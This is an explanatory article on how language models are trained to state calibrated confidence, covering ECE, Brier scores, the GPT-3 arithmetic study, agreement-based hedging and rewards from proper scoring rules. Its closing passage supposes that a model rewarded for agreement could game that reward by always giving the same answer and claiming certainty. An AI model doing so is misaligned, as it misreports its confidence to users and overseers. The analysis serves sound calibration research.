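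Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90 per cent confidence in 60 of them, and 75 per cent of those are right. It states 50 per cent confidence in the other 40, and half of those are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. A model that is right half the time can achieve an ECE of zero by stating 50 per cent for every answer, which doesn't help users find the wrong ones. The Brier score reveals this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always states 50 per cent has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that states 90 per cent for half of its answers and 10 per cent for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates, also has an ECE of zero but a better Brier score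 of 0.09.

### GPT-3 and arithmetic

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, to report its own uncertainty. They chose arithmetic partly because what is hard for GPT-3 differs greatly from what is hard for people, so the model could not succeed by imitating human doubt.

Researchers divided addition, subtraction and similar tasks into sub-tasks of varying difficulty and asked GPT-3 100 questions from each. They labeled every answer in a sub-task with the percentage of those questions GPT-3 got right. If it got 19 of the 100 right, all 100 answers were labeled "19%", including the correct ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples to produce the label after seeing a question and its own answer.

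They tested the model under distribution shift, meaning on questions unlike those in training. One test set covered multiplication and division, and the other contained questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table compares the stated percentages with three alternatives. For one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict the word "True" or "False" after each answer and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. Another used the same confidence for every answer, chosen to fit the training set. The calibration error is an ECE with equal-sized groups, and all scores are multiplied by 100.

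| Source of confidence | Several answers: Brier score | Several answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| One fixed confidence | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

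The stated percentages were clearly the best on questions with several answers. On multiplication and division, they had the largest calibration error, and their Brier score was about the same as that from giving one fixed number for every question. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated under distribution shift, which is fair for the first test set but overstates how well it did on the second.

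Because every question in a sub-task had the same label, GPT-3 might have learned only that certain kinds of question are hard. The researchers compared it with a simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's Brier score was five points better on multiplication and division, but less than one point better on questions with several answers. The evidence that GPT-3 used more than these surface features is therefore much stronger for multiplication and division.

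With 50 labelled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3's calibration was close to that of the fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that pretraining had already produced internal features related to the model's chances of being right. If so, fine-tuning mainly connects those features to words, which fits the finding that a model's token probabilities can separate right from wrong answers when its hedges do not.

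### Correcting the sampled frequencies

The share of a model's samples that give the same answer may overstate how likely that answer is to be right. Uncertainty distillation, a method from 2025, corrects for this before creating the labels. The developer sets aside some questions with known answers and uses them to measure how often answers at each sampled frequency are right. If answers that appear in 60 per cent of the samples are right only 45 per cent of the time, the method bases their label on 45 per cent.

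In tests on Llama and Mistral models with up to eight billion parameters, the fine-tuned models stated one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". These words have no exact numerical values, so the tests measured separation (the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence level than a wrong one) instead of ECE. On questions about everyday social situations, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.78. Sampling 20 answers at test time and grouping them by meaning scored 0.60 and took much more computation. The training and test questions came from the same tasks, so these results don't show whether the confidence levels remain accurate under distribution shift.

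The questions used for the correction should be new to the model. If it has already trained on them, its success reflects memorised answers and overstates what it knows about other questions. For a small T5 model that had not seen the questions, the method reached a separation of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the model's token probabilities. For a version that had trained on them, the method scored 0.87, slightly below the 0.89 for token probabilities.

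### Matching hedges to agreement

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) based their labels on agreement among a model's answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, is meant to match a model's wording to its own distribution of answers, whether or not those answers are true. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. Another language model then rewrote each answer to include one of nine phrases, from "impossible" for agreement of up to 10 per cent to "certain" for agreement above 90 per cent. In the film example, the correct answers would just qualify as "likely", which starts at 55 per cent.

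The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing the confidence an answer's wording conveys with the agreement among the model's samples. They averaged the results within ten bands of agreement, then across the bands. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording and the agreement are unrelated.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
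| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two other question sets, where the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 and 0.77. These sets differ from PopQA in style and difficulty, but all three consist of short factual questions, so the shift is smaller than in the GPT-3 experiment. Eikema and colleagues did not test long answers or conversations.

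The phrases for low agreement can mislead readers. On PopQA, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model described 54 per cent of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". In one answer, it said it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had directed the film *Two of Us*. A reader would take this as a denial, although the model was offering Michell as its answer. Low agreement means that the model has many candidate answers, not that it has evidence against a particular one. A phrase such as "this is only a guess" would express that better.

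### Training on right answers or on all answers

A developer must also decide which of the ten film answers to use in training. Using only the six correct ones encourages the model to name the right director. But doing this for every question removes the questions the model always gets wrong, which are the ones where it should express the most doubt. Using all ten answers gives more examples of low confidence but also trains the model to give wrong answers.

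Experiments with uncertainty distillation measured this trade-off by varying the number of wrong answers allowed for each question. The table gives the results for the small T5 model that had not been trained on the correction questions.

| Wrong answers allowed per question | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% |

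Allowing three wrong answers improved separation slightly but lowered accuracy by eight points. The T5 model that had already trained on the questions lost almost no accuracy, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

Eikema and colleagues kept every sampled answer because they wanted to preserve the model's original distribution. The accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on any of the three question sets. The GPT-3 experiment put the answer in the input and trained the model to produce only the confidence label, so the model could learn that an answer was doubtful largely without being trained to give it.

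### Facts the model does not know

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also affect how a model handles uncertainty, even if none of the examples mention uncertainty. A human-written answer may contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Training on that answer rewards the model for stating something it had no basis for, and the model might learn to do the same when answering other questions.

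Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by sorting facts according to what a model already knew. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples, then assigned the fact to one of four categories:

- highly known, if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts
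- maybe known, if it was right with some of them
- weakly known, if it was never right but at least one random sample was
- unknown, if no answer was right.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to its accuracy. After 50 epochs, when the model had learned everything in the set, the unknown facts clearly lowered its accuracy.

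A simple formula explained 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose the examples are half known and half unknown. If the model has learned 90 per cent of the known ones and 10 per cent of the unknown ones, K is 0.45, U is 0.05, and the formula predicts an accuracy of 39.8 per cent. If it has learned every example, the prediction falls to 36.4 per cent. For types of question that were not in the training set, the effects of K and U kept their directions but were less than half as large.

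The damage was greatest in a model trained only on unknown facts. It answered 95.6 per cent of the highly known test questions correctly when training stopped early, but 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs. The model had therefore lost access to many facts that it once recalled correctly every time.

Training only on highly known facts gave a lower overall accuracy (40.5 per cent) than training on maybe-known facts (43.6 per cent) or on a natural mixture of all four categories (43.5 per cent). Most of the benefit of maybe-known facts was on test questions of the same kind. A developer who removes every fact the model sometimes gets wrong would lose this benefit.

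These results don't directly show that the model became more likely to guess. Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, and their training data contained no examples of abstaining. Accuracy could have fallen because the model learned to give unsupported answers, because it forgot facts, or both. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found strong evidence of forgetting. When its models were trained on facts about new people, their knowledge of the people from pretraining deteriorated quickly, while they learned the new facts more slowly. Replaying data about the original people only partly solved the problem.

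*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which models answered unfamiliar test questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar training questions, which is evidence of a learned habit. This suggests that a developer could make unfamiliar examples useful by replacing their answers with "I don't know". The paper also cites research in which names learned as answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

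### Cutting doubtful claims or listing them

Long answers are harder to filter than one-word answers because they often mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of handling them. One removes the claims a model is uncertain about and rewrites the rest into a fluent answer. The other keeps the original answer and lists the uncertain claims at the end.

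The researchers looked for doubtful claims by examining the other words the model might have used. Suppose a training answer includes the claim that Paris has a population of 2 million. At the number, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "2", 0.1 to "two" and 0.3 to "3". These population figures total 0.9, and the two that keep the original meaning total 0.6, so the score for that token is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. The researchers multiplied the scores of all the tokens in a claim and subtracted the product from 1 to get its uncertainty. If the other tokens all score 1, this claim's uncertainty is 0.33.

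The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for three epochs on long human-written answers, then tested them on subjects not in the training data. The table shows results for biographies after training on all of LFRQA, a question-answering dataset that covers seven fields. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that a fact-checking system confirmed. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a baseline model, ignoring accuracy. The informativeness score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties. Both scores exclude the added lists.

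| Training answers | Llama: truthfulness | Llama: informativeness | Qwen: truthfulness | Qwen: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.2 | 15.6 | 49.6 | 47.5 |
| Doubtful claims removed | 70.5 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 39.7 |
| Doubtful claims listed | 49.8 | 15.8 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

Removing doubtful claims improved truthfulness in every comparison, more for Llama than for Qwen. It also made Llama's answers less informative every time, but its effect on how informative Qwen's answers were was mixed. Part of the gain in truthfulness may arise because a model trained on shorter answers keeps to the safest facts. Removing the same number of claims at random would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the doubtful ones.

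Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts do little harm when training stops early, but Wu and colleagues found harm after only three epochs. Each of the answers in the second study contained many claims, and the models had to choose how much detail to give as well as which facts to state. Detailed training answers could therefore make a model more likely to add doubtful claims before it has learned many of the new facts.

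Listing the doubtful claims had no statistically significant overall effect on how truthful or informative the main answers were, but it may still have done harm in some cases. The truthfulness of biographies fell by about five points in each Qwen model trained on at least 40 per cent of LFRQA without the second dataset used in some runs.

The lists matched the models' measured uncertainty fairly well but were poor at identifying errors. The researchers scored each model by averaging the percentage of false claims that it listed and the percentage of true claims that it left out. Random listing would score 50, and the models scored between 50.5 and 55.4 across the mixtures of training data in the main comparison. A model could score 54, for example, by listing 30 per cent of its false claims and 22 per cent of its true ones, so a user who checked only the listed claims would miss most of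 its mistakes.

Better training could not have improved this score much. Even with the exact uncertainty values and the best possible cut-off, scores would have been about 57 to 66, because models can be sure of false claims and unsure of true ones. The cut-off used in training was also somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues classed the most uncertain quarter of the dataset's claims as doubtful, so even a model that knew nearly all of them would learn to doubt a quarter.

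### Labels that go out of date

Uncertainty labels describe a model at one point in training, but later training can change which facts the model can recall. For the model trained on unknown facts, a label of "certain" would have suited its answers to the highly known questions before fine-tuning, but by the end it got 44 per cent of them wrong. Learning can also make a label too cautious. Wu and colleagues measured uncertainty in the base model and then trained it on answers that contained the claims it was uncertain about. If the model learns one of those claims, it also learns to express doubt that is no longer warranted.

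A developer can sample new answers and make new labels after each major stage of training, but this takes time. For Eikema and colleagues' models, creating one set of labelled data took 15 hours, compared with about two and a half for the fine-tuning. New labels can also become outdated if training on them changes the answers. In this case the changes seem to have been small, since the fine-tuned model's distribution of answers stayed close to the original's.

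### Hedges on facts the model knows

A model trained mostly on answers that express doubt could learn to hedge as a matter of style, just as Gemini learned to ask for clarification even on simple sums.

Both experiments with stated uncertainty show signs of this. GPT-3 typically got only 21 per cent of the questions in a training sub-task right, so most of the confidence labels it was trained on were low. Its stated confidence was then too low on the questions with several answers, where it typically got 65 per cent right. It also seemed able to state only percentages that had appeared in those labels.

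In Eikema and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning made the wording less faithful for about a tenth of the questions. Faithfulness fell most on questions where the model's samples agreed strongly. An unhedged answer already suited these questions, so adding "very likely" understated the model's confidence. A training set therefore needs plenty of plain answers to questions the model reliably gets right, along with hedged answers to the others.

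Another option is to leave the language model's wording alone. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* trains a separate small model to predict the distribution of answers the language model would give to a question. If that distribution is wide, the system can warn the user before the language model writes anything. On two question sets, this method predicted hallucinations about as well as sampling many answers did. It can't make the language model hedge out of habit because it doesn't change that model. However, the small model's predictions will become outdated if the language model is trained further.

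### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Labels made before fine-tuning stay fixed while the model changes. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by scoring the model's current answers and confidence. Lin and colleagues considered this approach more principled than their own if the reward came from a proper scoring rule. They chose supervised fine-tuning partly because it was easier to do with OpenAI's tools.

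A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score has this property. To reward accuracy as well, a developer could give one point for a right answer and subtract the squared error in the stated confidence:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward simplifies to

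p² − (q − p)²

For the film question, p is 0.6. Stating 60 per cent gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100 per cent gives only 0.20. The expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it rises as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The model therefore has an incentive both to find the best answer and to report accurately how likely it is to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model received only the penalty for miscalibration, it could avoid the penalty by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. If it received only the point for a right answer, its expected reward on the film question would be 0.6 whatever confidence it stated, so the reward would not train it to state its confidence accurately.

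Rewarding only right answers can also make earlier labels misleading. If training raises the model's success on the film question from six answers in ten to nine, the label "likely" becomes too cautious. On another question, the model's most common answer might be wrong, and training on other questions might make it give that answer every time. A label based on the old samples would still warn the user, but one based on new samples would be "certain". Preference training can also discourage hedging if its reward model penalises hedges, as some do. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which shows that later training stages can harm calibration but not which of these mechanisms was responsible.

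Reinforcement learning can also help. Eikema and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Band and colleagues that combines it with supervised fine-tuning to make the hedges in long answers match how often the claims are right. Supervised examples can teach a model how to express doubt, and the reward can then adjust how often it does so as its knowledge changes.

A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. One supervised method in the GPT-3 experiment used such a rule, because the loss for predicting "True" or "False" is lowest when the model gives "True" a probability equal to its actual chance of being correct. This method had the lowest calibration error on multiplication and division, at 7.1, but the highest on questions with several answers, at 38.4. The variety of training questions therefore matters when training with rewards as well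 as with labels.

Rewards of this kind also work only for questions with a known answer or a reliable test. Replacing accuracy with agreement would remove this limit, but p in the formula above would then be the rate at which the model's answers agree. The model could get the full reward by giving the same answer every time and reporting that it is certain. Agreement labels made before fine-tuning do not create this incentive, because the model cannot change the samples they are based on.
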